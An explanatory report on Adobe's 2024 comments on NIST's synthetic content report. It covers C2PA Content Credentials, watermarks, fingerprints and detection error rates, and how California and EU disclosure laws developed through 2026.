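# Adobe's 2024 comments on NIST's synthetic content report (NIST AI 100-4)

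## Content provenance and NIST's assignment, 2019 to April 2024

On April 29, 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft report on ways to show where digital content came from and whether AI made it. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, filed comments on June 2. NIST issued the final report, AI 100-4, that November.

Adobe had a stake in the subject because it had spent five years developing one of the techniques in the draft, a signed record attached to a file that describes how the file was made and what happened to it afterwards. Specialists call this origin and history the content's provenance. NIST's main concern was synthetic content, which Executive Order 14110 defined as images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. But a provenance record can also describe a photograph from an ordinary camera.

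### Four techniques

Provenance metadata describes where content came from and how it was edited. It is stored in the file or in an outside repository linked to the file. Image formats have long had standard fields for camera settings, time, place and author, but anyone who can edit the file can rewrite them. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The signer runs the data through an algorithm using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed the data and that it has not changed since. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) compares this to notarization because the signature shows that the signer attested to the metadata, which may still be wrong.

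A watermark puts the information into the pixels, sound samples or words. It can be a visible logo or a change too slight to notice, such as altering the last binary digit of certain pixel values. A robust watermark survives the resizing and resaving that destroy metadata, but it holds little data. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), both of Adobe, put the usual capacity at a few hundred bits in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, which is enough for an identifier but far too little for an editing history. They concede that a determined attacker can strip a watermark or copy it onto another image. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a camera took the picture.

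A fingerprint is an identifier that software computes from the content. Nobody has to embed anything, so the method works on old archives and an attacker has nothing to remove. Some fingerprints change completely if a single bit of the file changes. Others, called perceptual hashes, stay similar when someone crops or compresses the image. Both kinds are only search keys, so they are useful only if someone has already stored a record under them. Approximate matching can also return the wrong record, and the risk grows with the size of the collection. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, estimate that a service holding millions of items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower.

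In content-based detection, a person or program examines the content for signs that AI made or altered it. The method doesn't need a provenance record, so it can be used on files whose makers recorded nothing and are uncooperative. The result is a judgment with some rate of error. It doesn't include an author, date or list of edits, and the method can't detect a false caption on a genuine photograph.

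### One photograph, from camera to reader

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main technical specification for signed provenance metadata. Records that follow the specification carry the brand name Content Credentials, and engineers call each one a manifest.

Suppose a press photographer has a camera that supports the standard. In the example in C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. These are details of the camera, a thumbnail, and a hash of the image. A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. The camera lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim with its private key, and embeds the whole bundle in the JPEG file.

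The hashes are nested, so one signature protects the image, the assertion and the claim. If someone alters the image, it no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they change that hash to fit, the assertion no longer matches the hash in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature is no longer valid.

The signature comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the key. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate. The signer is normally a device or a program. Since version 2.0, C2PA has left the identity of people and organizations to optional extra assertions. The camera can also get a time-stamp from an independent authority. Without one, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires.

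Next the photographer crops and brightens the picture in editing software that supports the standard. The software checks the camera's manifest, then writes and signs a second one. The second manifest names the original photograph as an "ingredient", lists the crop and the colour change, and holds a hash of the new pixels. The camera's manifest stays in the file, but later readers can't test it against the original pixels because the edited file no longer contains them. C2PA therefore has the editing software record the result of its own check, and later readers rely on that record.

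The same mechanism handles composites, where each source picture becomes an ingredient with its own history. It also covers AI generation, where the prompt can be an ingredient.

When the picture reaches a reader, a browser or checking tool recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the latest manifest, and verifies the signature. It then checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list, which names the authorities whose certificates the tool accepts. C2PA grades the manifest as "well-formed" if it follows the format, "valid" if the signature holds and the certificate was in date and unrevoked, and "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to a listed authority. This last check was still immature when NIST was drafting its report. C2PA had provided for an official trust list in January 2024, but C2PA (2025) describes the list as internal and unofficial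 until C2PA opened a public conformance programme.

If someone changes even one pixel after the final signature, the hash no longer matches. For this kind of failure, C2PA advises software makers to hide the credentials or tell the reader that there is a problem and they can't be viewed. But where a photographer has made a light edit in a program without C2PA support, C2PA suggests showing the camera's original record with the warning "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance." A harmless touch-up and a forgery cause the same hash mismatch, so software can't tell from the mismatch alone which message to show.

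If somebody strips the metadata, the reader sees no icon or warning, just as with a picture that never had a record. According to C2PA's own threat model, the signatures offer no protection against complete removal. Removal also doesn't require an attacker. Collomosse and Parsons wrote in 2024 that all social media sites were routinely stripping the data from images.

Every check still passes if the signer puts a false statement in the metadata. The checks also pass in C2PA's example of a photograph of a high-definition television screen, where the camera correctly signs what came through the lens, but the reader takes a staged image for a real event. The reader learns which device or program signed the picture, and sees a warning if the signer's certificate does not lead to a recognized authority. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a cruder deception that involves no cryptography,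 in which someone pastes the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no credentials.

### Recovering a stripped record

C2PA addresses metadata stripping with the Durable Content Credential, which backs up the signed metadata with a watermark and a fingerprint. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe co-founded to promote the standard, describes the procedure in *Durable Content Credentials*. The publisher's software hides a short identifier in the picture as a watermark, then computes a fingerprint. It writes both into the credential, signs the credential, embeds one copy in the file and stores another online.

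If a social network strips the credential from the file, a browser extension can detect the watermark, read the identifier and fetch the stored credential. It compares the picture with the fingerprint in that credential, then verifies the signature.

The fingerprint is meant to catch forged watermarks. An attacker might copy the watermark from a real news photograph onto a fake. The lookup would then return the real photograph's credentials, but the fingerprint in them would not match the fake. Because of the watermark, the browser does not have to run a fingerprint search on every picture that lacks metadata, a practice Collomosse and Parsons object to for reasons of scale and privacy.

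In their tests of TrustMark, the watermark that Adobe has released as open source, about 96 percent of the embedded bits came through correctly. Repairing four wrong bits in 100 takes 28 bits of error correction, which leaves 72 for the identifier. That allows 2^72 different values, ample for labelling pictures, but leaves no room for a digital signature, so the signed fingerprint has to be kept in the stored credential.

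Recovery gives weaker assurance than an intact file. The network's resized copy no longer matches the original hash, so the link between picture and record depends on the watermark and visual resemblance. C2PA recommends that users review fingerprint matches themselves. Recovery also requires keeping a record on someone's server, and the Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that a photojournalist worried about privacy may prefer not to use it.

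The initiative has described the combination as achieving "permanent, immutable provenance". Kazempourradi and colleagues measured much weaker performance in October 2026. They ran openly available watermarks and fingerprints on the same attacked copies of images, and at least one of the two methods succeeded on 69 percent of them. The error-correcting detector of every TrustMark version also reported a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of images that had none, so the researchers advise testing for the particular identifier a verifier expects. Adobe's full system might do better, because the benchmark covered only open models and Adobe has not released the code for its image comparator.

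### Adobe's stake

Adobe co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 as a community of media and technology companies, charities and academics. In February 2021, Adobe launched C2PA with Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that makes camera software for verified images. C2PA writes the specification for the standard, and the initiative promotes the standard and builds free tools. C2PA (2022) announced version 1.0 of the specification on January 26, 2022. Leonard Rosenthol, a senior scientist at Adobe, chaired the technical working group at the time.

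Adobe put the standard into its own products early. Since 2022, every image downloaded from Adobe Stock, its picture library, has come with Content Credentials. In March 2023, Adobe introduced Firefly, a family of image-generating models, and decided that everything Firefly produced would carry a credential naming the model and its version. In a case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI a year later, Adobe counted nearly six billion Firefly assets. Adobe's terms of use forbid customers from removing the credentials.

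Adobe has a clear commercial interest in these records. The editing software, stock pictures and image generator it sells already attach them, so a law or platform rule calling for them would cost Adobe less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. The case study also presents credentials as a selling point for brands afraid of fakes and for artists who want credit. But the specification is open and royalty-free, so competitors can build on it without paying Adobe, and Quartz reported that Adobe makes no money from taking part in either group. Any benefit to Adobe would therefore come through its products.

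Adobe has also made larger claims for the technology than C2PA, the standards body, has. In the case study, Adobe defined success as "ubiquity" and expected that a missing credential would become a sign that a file "deserves a second look". C2PA says it does not want to create two tiers of media, and that nobody should judge a particular file purely on whether it has credentials. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a missing credential will look more suspicious as credentials become more common.

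On April 24, 2024, five days before NIST released its draft, Dana Rao (2024), then Adobe's general counsel, went further and looked forward to people being able to "know instantly whether something they see online is real or fake". The technology cannot deliver that, as the photograph of the television screen shows. A valid credential establishes who signed a record and whether it has changed, but not whether the scene was real.

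### The executive order and the request for information

Rao also wrote that Adobe had been "honored to advise" on federal AI policy, including the order that led to NIST's report. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.5(a) called for the Secretary of Commerce to report to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, and the president's national security adviser. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, did the technical work.

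According to NIST's *Synthetic Content* (2023), the report had to identify existing and potential standards, tools and practices for authenticating content, tracking its provenance, detecting synthetic content and labelling it, for example with watermarks. It also had to cover preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, testing the software used for all these purposes, and auditing and maintaining synthetic content. The assignment included both provenance and detection without ranking them.

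NIST issued a request for information on its assignments under the order and lists about 240 responses. Adobe, Microsoft, Truepic and the watermarking company Digimarc all filed on February 2, 2024. C2PA had filed the day before, so the standard's backers commented both separately and as a coalition. Other respondents included AI developers such as Google and OpenAI, and civil-society groups such as WITNESS and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. NIST used these responses and the work of its public working group on generative AI to write the draft it released on April 29.

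## Adobe's June 2024 comments and the case against relying on detection

NIST gave the public just under five weeks to comment. In its formal request, NIST (2024) set a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on June 2 for this draft and three others it had written under the same executive order. It warned that it would not keep any submission confidential.

In the synthetic content draft, NIST asked whether the text was clear and complete and whether it covered the whole technical field. It requested information on the latest ways of tracking provenance, including watermarks, and on methods for testing them. It also sought further ways to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, and ideas for future standards. NIST did not ask which technique should have priority, so a company that wanted it to favor one had to raise the matter itself.

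### How the draft divided the work

NIST wrote that none of the techniques was a comprehensive solution on its own and, rather than ranking them, matched them with the people likely to find them useful. Provenance tracking might help "resourced good faith actors" who want audiences to be able to check their content. Detection was better suited to "narrow use cases for analysts", or to platforms and specialist civil-society groups, because ordinary readers may find the results hard to interpret. For high-stakes work such as election security, NIST favoured using more than one method to avoid relying too heavily on any one.

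The draft used "detection" to cover automated judgments from the content alone, people working alongside such tools, and software that looks for a watermark or metadata. Adobe objects to the automated judgments, but its own Durable Content Credentials depend on watermark detection.

On metadata, NIST named C2PA and the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news-industry standards body whose photo metadata includes a tag for AI-generated pictures. Google, Midjourney and Shutterstock were starting to use that tag. NIST did not choose between the two bodies. It said a metadata record is complete only if every camera, program and platform that handles the file uses the same framework, which it thought would be hard to achieve. It also cited research in which people lacked confidence in media without provenance information and did not clearly separate a file's provenance from its credibility.

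Before Adobe commented on the draft, NIST had accepted much of the case against detection as a tool for the general public. It was also more doubtful about provenance than Adobe was.

Partnership on AI (2024), the nonprofit that had published Adobe's case study on Firefly, asked NIST to expand its discussion of signed metadata from part of a section into a separate, more detailed section covering both its limits and its opportunities. The group also proposed measuring how much real-world content carries false signals, such as a fake C2PA label, and comparing labels with other sources of context, such as notes users add to social media posts. These tests would show whether credentials help readers, which can't be determined by checking that the signatures work.

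### "Detection is not the answer"

NIST lists 48 submissions on the draft. Adobe filed on June 2, and C2PA and Truepic filed on May 31. Searches did not find the text of any of these three letters, so this account of Adobe's position relies on other documents by the company or its staff.

The most direct of them came seven months before the letter, on November 8, 2023, when Andy Parsons, who ran the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, gave a written statement to a Senate forum on AI and elections. Parsons (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, wrote that "we believe detection is not the answer". He argued that detectors misclassify too much fake media for the public to rely on them. He also argued that "you can't retract lies at scale", since the verdict often comes after millions of people have seen the fake and believed it.

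The figures in the draft support his point about errors. NIST reported that image detectors were right in 52 to 76 percent of cases on unprocessed files, and in 50 to 62 percent after the kind of compression and resizing common on social media. Random guessing would score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. NIST also noted that training a detector to recognize one image generator is fairly easy, but such a detector does not work well on images from others, and in practice the generator is often unknown.

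The detectors did better on another measure, AUC, with scores of 75 to 93 percent before processing and 53 to 91 percent after. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic image a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one. A detector with a high AUC and low accuracy tends to rank synthetic images above authentic ones, but its threshold for flagging an image is wrong for the images being tested. Someone who knows the material can sometimes adjust the threshold, but a member of the public who gets a yes or no from a website can't.

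### False alarms among a million images

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if most of the images it checked were authentic. As an invented example, a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 1 percent are synthetic. Its detector catches 95 percent of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 5 percent of the authentic ones. It therefore flags 9,500 synthetic images and 49,500 authentic ones, so only about 16 percent of its flags are correct.

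The result depends heavily on the mix of images. The table uses the same imaginary detector on three different sets of a million.

| Share that is synthetic | Synthetic images flagged | Authentic images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

The bottom row may describe an analyst who receives only suspicious files, while the top row may describe a platform that scans every holiday photograph. This difference is a good reason for NIST's view that detection suits analysts. For 95 percent of the flags in the top row to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one authentic image in 2,000.

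The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) raises the same concern without the calculations. The civil-liberties group warned that error rates "could balloon" when platforms apply these tools at scale, with authentic content wrongly labelled and synthetic content missed. It was also concerned that audio detectors might wrongly mark speech in other languages as synthetic, because developers design and test most of them in English. The comment only partly supports Adobe, because the group applied its warning to labelling as well as detection and endorsed NIST's view that every method had limits.

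A detector that is bad at labelling images can still be useful for sorting them. In the top row, the detector flags 59,000 images, about 6 percent of the total, including 95 percent of all the synthetic ones. Human reviewers could start with the flagged images, and readers would not have to see the detector's raw results.

Parsons's complaint that detection comes too late is weaker on its own, because a platform can run a detector when someone uploads a picture, before anyone else has seen it. The error rate makes the complaint stronger. A platform that acts on every flag immediately holds up or mislabels 49,500 authentic images, but waiting for people to review the flags gives the fakes time to spread.

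Parsons also raised an objection that would apply even to a perfect detector. He expected that most content would soon contain some AI-generated pixels, and he described a candidate who uses AI to remove a distracting background from a photograph of herself shaking hands with voters. An "AI" label would be accurate, but it would not help anyone decide whether to trust the picture, which still shows a real event. A list of edits might help. I think this is his best argument for provenance over detection, though it depends on the candidate's software recording the edit accurately.

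### What a missing credential tells a reader

The obvious objection to Parsons's argument is that detection needs no cooperation from the person who made the file. One of his own examples was a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that moved financial markets. Whoever makes such a picture has no reason to attach an honest credential to it. The lack of a credential wouldn't show that the picture is fake, because most genuine photographs lack one too.

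Parsons wrote that once people were used to seeing provenance on important news, they would "know to be skeptical" of important content without it. Adobe kept working towards this, and in *How smart public policy can supercharge AI innovation and fuel growth* (2025) it described itself as leading an effort to "universalize" Content Credentials.

If none of the 10,000 synthetic images in the invented million has a credential and 5 percent of the authentic ones do, 950,500 images lack one, and about 1.05 percent of those are synthetic. The share among all the images is 1 percent, so the reader learns almost nothing from a missing credential. If 90 percent of the authentic images had credentials, about 9 percent of the images without them would be synthetic, still below the detector's 16 percent. A missing credential is as informative as the detector's flag only when about 95 percent of authentic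 images reach the reader with their credentials intact.

That is very hard to achieve across the whole internet but much more realistic for a single publisher. If a news agency signs every picture it releases and the platform preserves the signatures, an unsigned picture bearing the agency's name deserves suspicion. Credentials, like detectors, give more reliable warnings in a narrow setting where someone knows what to expect. But a valid credential can also link a picture to a known signer, which a detector can't do.

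Verance (2024), a company that makes watermarks for broadcasters, based its comments on the future Parsons described. It argued that provenance matters as much for authentic media as for synthetic media, because producers of disinformation will always have tools that attach no labels. If official statements and trusted news also carried no signal, the public would have no way to tell them from disinformation. Verance compared the goal to the padlock in a web browser, which people learned to look for and to be cautious without.

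From this, Verance concluded that forging provenance is a greater danger than removing it. It reasoned that removal only makes the audience more suspicious, while a forged record can attribute false content to a trusted organization. The claim about removal assumes that almost all trustworthy content already has a record. Where few files have one, removing it arouses no suspicion, and an honest publisher loses its proof without anyone noticing. The claim about forgery holds at any level of adoption, and forgery becomes more rewarding as people learn to trust the records.

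Verance also accused NIST of discussing attacks on watermarks in detail while ignoring attacks on signed metadata and fingerprints. This is wrong about metadata, because NIST had described how an attacker might trick someone into signing the wrong document or change the information before the software computes the signature. The criticism was fairer for fingerprints, since NIST's paragraph on using them to find metadata did not mention attacks.

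### Keeping the record attached

Every version of Adobe's plan depends on the provenance record reaching the reader. Parsons told the senators that the information in a credential "travels with a piece of content wherever it goes", but he later warned that a platform might strip it and asked Congress to require that provenance stay with content everywhere. The request reflects the situation at the time more accurately, because credentials did not reliably stay with content. As fallbacks, he offered the watermark and a matching service on Adobe's public Verify site, which could recover the record if the creator had stored a copy in the cloud.

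He also wanted Congress to consider requiring political campaigns to attach Content Credentials to their online communications, and said that Adobe had asked the Federal Election Commission to require them, or something similar, in federal campaign material. He wanted federal agencies to publish guidance for state and local election officials, and the House and Senate to attach provenance information to their own content. In its policy slides, Adobe (2024) made the milder request that governments adopt Content Credentials themselves and raise public awareness of harmful synthetic content.

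A campaign rule would let voters check what a candidate's team really published. It would do less about anonymous fakes, because their makers would ignore it. It also fits poorly with Adobe's description of the technology as opt-in. Parsons accepted that some creators would leave out their names or attach nothing because they feared reprisals. The public scepticism he hoped for would affect them as well as forgers, and NIST's research on people's lack of confidence in unlabelled media suggests this is a real risk.

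World Privacy Forum (2024) saw a conflict between demanding that platforms keep metadata and data minimization, the principle of collecting and sharing no more personal information than a task requires. Keeping metadata makes provenance tracking work better. But metadata can identify the person who made a file and show when and where they made it, and it may end up in job applications, immigration papers or medical scans. Platforms sometimes strip metadata to protect people from this exposure.

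Adobe's answer, given in its slides, is that identity should always be optional and that creators decide whether to include details such as date and location. NIST also recommended that users be able to opt in and to control what is removed. The World Privacy Forum thought such choice would be extremely difficult to make work for metadata, because the information passes to other parties and across borders after the person has decided. It hoped for a technical solution but expected that legal limits on use might be necessary.

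The fallbacks make this problem harder. The privacy group noted that when a watermark refers to a record held elsewhere, several systems may hold copies, and each copy is another place where the information can leak. Someone who deliberately strips a file's metadata before posting it also doesn't remove the information if the watermark survives and the stored record is still online. A platform that has to preserve provenance would need a way to tell whether a forger stripped the file to hide evidence or a source did so to protect their identity, but the file looks the same in both cases.

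### Watermarks that work together, and who writes the standard

Verance and Adobe wanted much the same thing from watermarks. Verance complained that NIST had treated a watermark mainly as a label carrying its own message and had overlooked its use as a pointer to metadata stored elsewhere. Television already used watermarks this way. NIST had cited two broadcasting standards that specify how a watermark carries data, but not the companion standard, ATSC A/336, which lets a receiver use the watermark to fetch information from a server. Verance sells this kind of watermark, so it had an interest in the correction. The omission still mattered, because a watermark's value for provenance comes mostly from the record it leads to.

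NIST had pointed out a practical obstacle to using watermarks at scale. If every AI developer invents its own watermark, people need a different detector for each. Making the detectors public would help, but an attacker could then keep altering or regenerating an image until the detector gave the wrong answer.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a partial solution. Adobe and Digimarc, which use different watermarking technologies, demonstrated a single browser extension that could detect both watermarks and fetch the matching credentials. Additions to the C2PA specification define how independent providers can look up each other's records. The demonstration addresses the inconvenience of separate detectors, but not the threat from attackers who have their own copy of the detector. It also involved only two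 companies, far short of the whole industry.

This kind of interoperability requires someone to write a single standard that others agree to use. Parsons called C2PA an independent nonprofit standards organization. The World Privacy Forum was wary of "quasi-standards" written mainly by organizations that would be subject to them, outside the codes of conduct of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It asked NIST to set up an internal team to check that the development process was fair and gave civil society and vulnerable groups a meaningful role.

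That criticism applies quite well to C2PA in 2024, since companies that sold cameras, editing software and AI models were writing the rules for records their own products would produce. The specification's openness only partly answers it, because a photographer worried about her safety still had no vote on what the next version would require.

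## Provenance metadata in law, products and platforms, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, two months after NIST issued the final report the order had called for. The report was non-binding advice, so the revocation did not by itself cancel it. Binding rules on provenance came later, from California and the European Union.

### Guidance from four security agencies

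Also in January 2025, the US National Security Agency and its cybersecurity partners in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom urged organizations to prepare for Content Credentials, especially durable ones. In their guidance, the agencies refer readers to NIST's report for a fuller survey of provenance methods. They advise organizations to start by keeping metadata unaltered when they receive, store and publish files, and to extend this practice to suppliers and subcontractors. They acknowledge that this could be a significant challenge for some.

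Their view of detection was close to Adobe's but less dismissive. They called it a passive approach that "will always be a cat and mouse game", but expected it to remain necessary because some people who make or share media will not disclose where it came from. They recommended combining provenance with detection, education and legislation.

They disagreed with Adobe about files that have no credentials. They wrote that a missing record "should not automatically make media less trustworthy", since people may withhold information for privacy or commercial reasons, or lack the technology to record it. But they also predicted that if credentials became common, the public might still grow suspicious of files without them.

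Several of the uses the agencies proposed are narrow, in that the person checking a file already knows who should have signed it. For instance, a ransomware gang may publish documents to prove it has broken into a company. A company that signs and time-stamps its files can better judge whether the documents are its own. The agencies also suggested credentials for satellite images, crime-scene photographs and national archives. Archives need special care because some hold pictures doctored long ago, such as the Soviet photographs from which Stalin's censors erased people. An archive's signature on one of these would show where the scan came from, but not whether the original photograph had been doctored.

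The guidance also describes a flaw in an early version of the C2PA specification. Checking tools had accepted "self-signed" certificates as trusted, even though anyone can create one to vouch for their own identity. C2PA corrected this with its trust list, so whoever maintains that list now decides which signers readers see as trusted.

### Adobe's app and a shared watermark lookup

In April 2025 Adobe released a public beta of Content Authenticity, a free web app for attaching durable credentials. According to PetaPixel's *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App*, users could sign up to 50 JPEG or PNG files at once, including work made without Adobe software. They could also add their social media accounts and a name verified through LinkedIn, and ask AI developers not to train on the work. Adobe acknowledged that these requests would depend on future regulation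 and on other companies' willingness to respect them.

Adobe presented the app mainly as a way for creators to get credit, which gives honest photographers a reason to use it even if nobody is trying to fake their pictures. But this does little to reach readers who don't look for credentials. At launch, people viewed credentials through a Chrome extension or the app's inspection tool, and LinkedIn was only planning to show the creator's verified name beside a picture.

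Tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that photographers shouldn't rely on a durable credential to stay connected to a picture after someone takes a screenshot, although PetaPixel told them that it does.

The Content Authenticity Initiative explains how the browser extension in Adobe's joint demonstration with Digimarc determined which company's software to use. Each picture has two watermarks. One contains the identifier for the stored credential. The other, made with Adobe's open-source TrustMark, identifies the technology used for the first. The browser reads the TrustMark watermark, loads the right decoder, extracts the identifier and requests the record from the company that holds it, following the lookup rules that C2PA had added to its specification.

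This arrangement lets Digimarc take part while keeping its decoder proprietary, but it adds a second point of failure. If editing destroys the signpost, the browser may never find the identifier, even if the identifier's watermark is intact. TrustMark's tendency to report watermarks in unmarked images matters less here, because a false signpost should usually lead only to a failed lookup.

The initiative introduced the demonstration by conceding that it "remains common" for credentials to disappear as images circulate, although LinkedIn and TikTok had built in support for them. The concession is credible because the initiative exists to promote credentials. But the initiative gave no count of platforms or files, so the concession can't show how often a credential survives an upload.

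### Disclosure duties in California

California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024. Legislators later delayed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The EU's marking duty for new AI systems also began on August 2. Governor Gavin Newsom then signed two bills on September 30 that changed the California rules again.

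| Date | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | California: AI providers with over 1 million monthly users | Hidden disclosure in AI media, optional visible label, free detection tool |
| August 2, 2026 | EU: providers of AI systems new to the market from this date | Machine-readable marking |
| September 30, 2026 | California: providers of publicly accessible generative AI, whatever their size | Hidden disclosure, free verification tool |
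| December 2, 2026 | EU: providers of AI systems already on the market before August 2 | Machine-readable marking |
| January 1, 2027 | California: online platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Find and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it |

The first of the two bills, SB 1000, took effect immediately. It covers images, video and audio that a provider's AI system creates or alters. It requires a "latent disclosure", meaning information hidden in the content (CalMatters, 2026). The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider can include these details directly or through a link to a permanent website. The link option suits the design Adobe and Verance favored, in which a watermark points to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

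SB 1000 also requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Ordinary C2PA metadata is hard to alter without detection but easy to delete, so it doesn't seem to meet this test on its own. A watermark comes closer. But the whole duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, and regulators or courts will have to decide how much protection this requires.

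Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the bill replaced the original Act's "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". The change suits Adobe's argument, but the tools differ less than their names. Under both versions, the tool must help users assess whether the provider's own system made or altered a file, and must report any provenance data it finds about that system. Neither version requires the tool to identify images made by another company's system. Providers can now also send users to a suitable third-party tool, which makes it easier for several providers to share one.

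The bill drops the requirement to offer users a visible label. Legislators declared that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. Their decision avoids that conflict, but readers now depend more on software to find and display the disclosure.

Providers do not have to disclose a "minor modification", such as cropping, resizing, sharpening or a change to brightness or color. That list does not include removing an object from the background, so if the candidate in Parsons's example used AI to remove a distraction behind her, her photograph would probably carry a disclosure that AI had altered it. SB 1000 does not require the disclosure to describe the edit, the detail that made Parsons's example persuasive. C2PA metadata can include that description, but a provider could comply while recording much less.

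The bill also covers companies that license an AI system and remove its disclosures. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has done this must, within 72 hours, either end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and to tell the provider what it did. If it fails to report, or reports that it did neither, the provider must inform the state attorney general. Providers do not have to monitor licensees, so the procedure applies only to violations brought to their attention.

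### The European marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output, in a machine-readable form, as generated or manipulated by AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to comply. Unlike California's disclosure duty, the European one includes text. Text is the hardest medium for provenance metadata because copying a paragraph out of a document leaves the document's metadata behind, and the security agencies noted that text often can't rely on file-level data.

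The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), published on the day of the December deadline, that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies the EU classes as small mid-caps, the new regulation caps the fine at the lower figure. The outlet also reported that Poland's AI office, which it called the first fully formed national enforcement body in the EU, began work on October 28 with powers to inspect companies and order them to stop using a system.

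The European duty does not apply to software that only assists with editing and does not substantially change the material. This test is broader than California's list of minor modifications and leaves more to interpretation. A photographer who uses AI to repair a scratch might need a disclosure in California but not in Europe.

The European Commission had published guidelines on how to comply, and the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that there was also a voluntary code of practice on marking. But on December 2 officials were still drafting common technical standards for marking and for making detection tools work together. A company using C2PA metadata could therefore show that it had adopted an established method, but it couldn't be certain that the method was enough to comply.

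The two sets of rules are at least similar in approach. In a statement on the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three academics who chaired the European working group on marking described its rules as aligned with California's. They said this before SB 1000 changed the California Act.

### Automatic metadata across Adobe's products

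Adobe began automatically attaching credentials to Firefly's output in 2023. In August 2026 it began a wider rollout of automatic C2PA metadata for AI-generated and AI-edited content, covering its creative, document and Firefly products and CX Enterprise, its marketing and publishing software for companies. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) states that automatic attachment "cannot be turned off" for CX Enterprise customers, and cites the new transparency laws as the reason.

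The metadata may include the name and version of the AI system, the model used, the time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated or edited the content. This list is close to California's. Adobe's explanation is also broadly fair, because California requires providers to put the hidden disclosure in all qualifying content and does not let users decline it. The laws did not require Adobe to choose C2PA, but Adobe had spent years building the standard into its products.

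The automatic metadata is only partly consistent with Adobe's 2024 position that creators should decide whether to include their identity, the date and the location. Adobe's list of attached details omits the user's name and location but includes the date and time. CX Enterprise customers also can't opt out of all metadata after using AI. The 2025 app uses the same standard but lets creators choose whether to sign a file.

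Some customers had objected to mandatory credentials well before the rollout. In *Don't force Content Credentials*, a post on Adobe's user forum, Virgil at Convincible (2024) praised the technology but argued that people should control it. He said Adobe's system could attach credentials because a file had once contained AI material, even if the user had since removed all of it. He also saw no good way to set a threshold for how much AI editing should trigger credentials, because using AI to remove a few specks of dust is harmless, while a small change elsewhere could deceive people.

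His was one person's complaint and drew no replies, but it describes a real problem with recording an image's history. A credential that lists a deleted AI element may accurately describe how someone made the picture but mislead a reader about what is in it now. Adobe's current system keeps the histories of all the sources in a composite, which gives investigators more information but makes anyone who sees only a short "AI" label more likely to be misled in this way.

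Virgil also warned that requiring credentials would create false confidence in pictures without them. The new laws make this more plausible, because they require marks on synthetic content but leave most ordinary photographs unmarked. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 of a million images were synthetic. If 8,000 of those now carried a mark and none of the authentic images did, only 2,000 of the remaining 992,000 images would be synthetic, about 0.2 percent. A reader would be right to think an unmarked picture was less likely to be synthetic than before. But a large share of those 2,000 would come from the people most determined to deceive, so a missing mark would be least reassuring for deliberately deceptive images.

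This is the opposite of the future Parsons described, in which trusted media would carry credentials and readers would be wary of everything else. Automatically marking AI content does little to bring that future closer. Getting there would require many more cameras and publishers to sign authentic pictures, and platforms to leave the signatures in place.

Adobe calls the new metadata "durable", but promises only that it is designed to stay with content moving between compatible applications and platforms. Its explanation discusses visible watermarks but does not mention the hidden watermark and fingerprint that define a Durable Content Credential. Adobe also tells customers that it does not control what other services do with the metadata and advises them to check each platform's rules.

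### What platforms must do from January 2027

Parsons had asked Congress in 2023 to require that provenance stay with content everywhere, and California later adopted a limited version of this. AB 2713, the second bill Newsom signed on September 30, settles the duties of large social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass-messaging services. Those duties begin on January 1, 2027.

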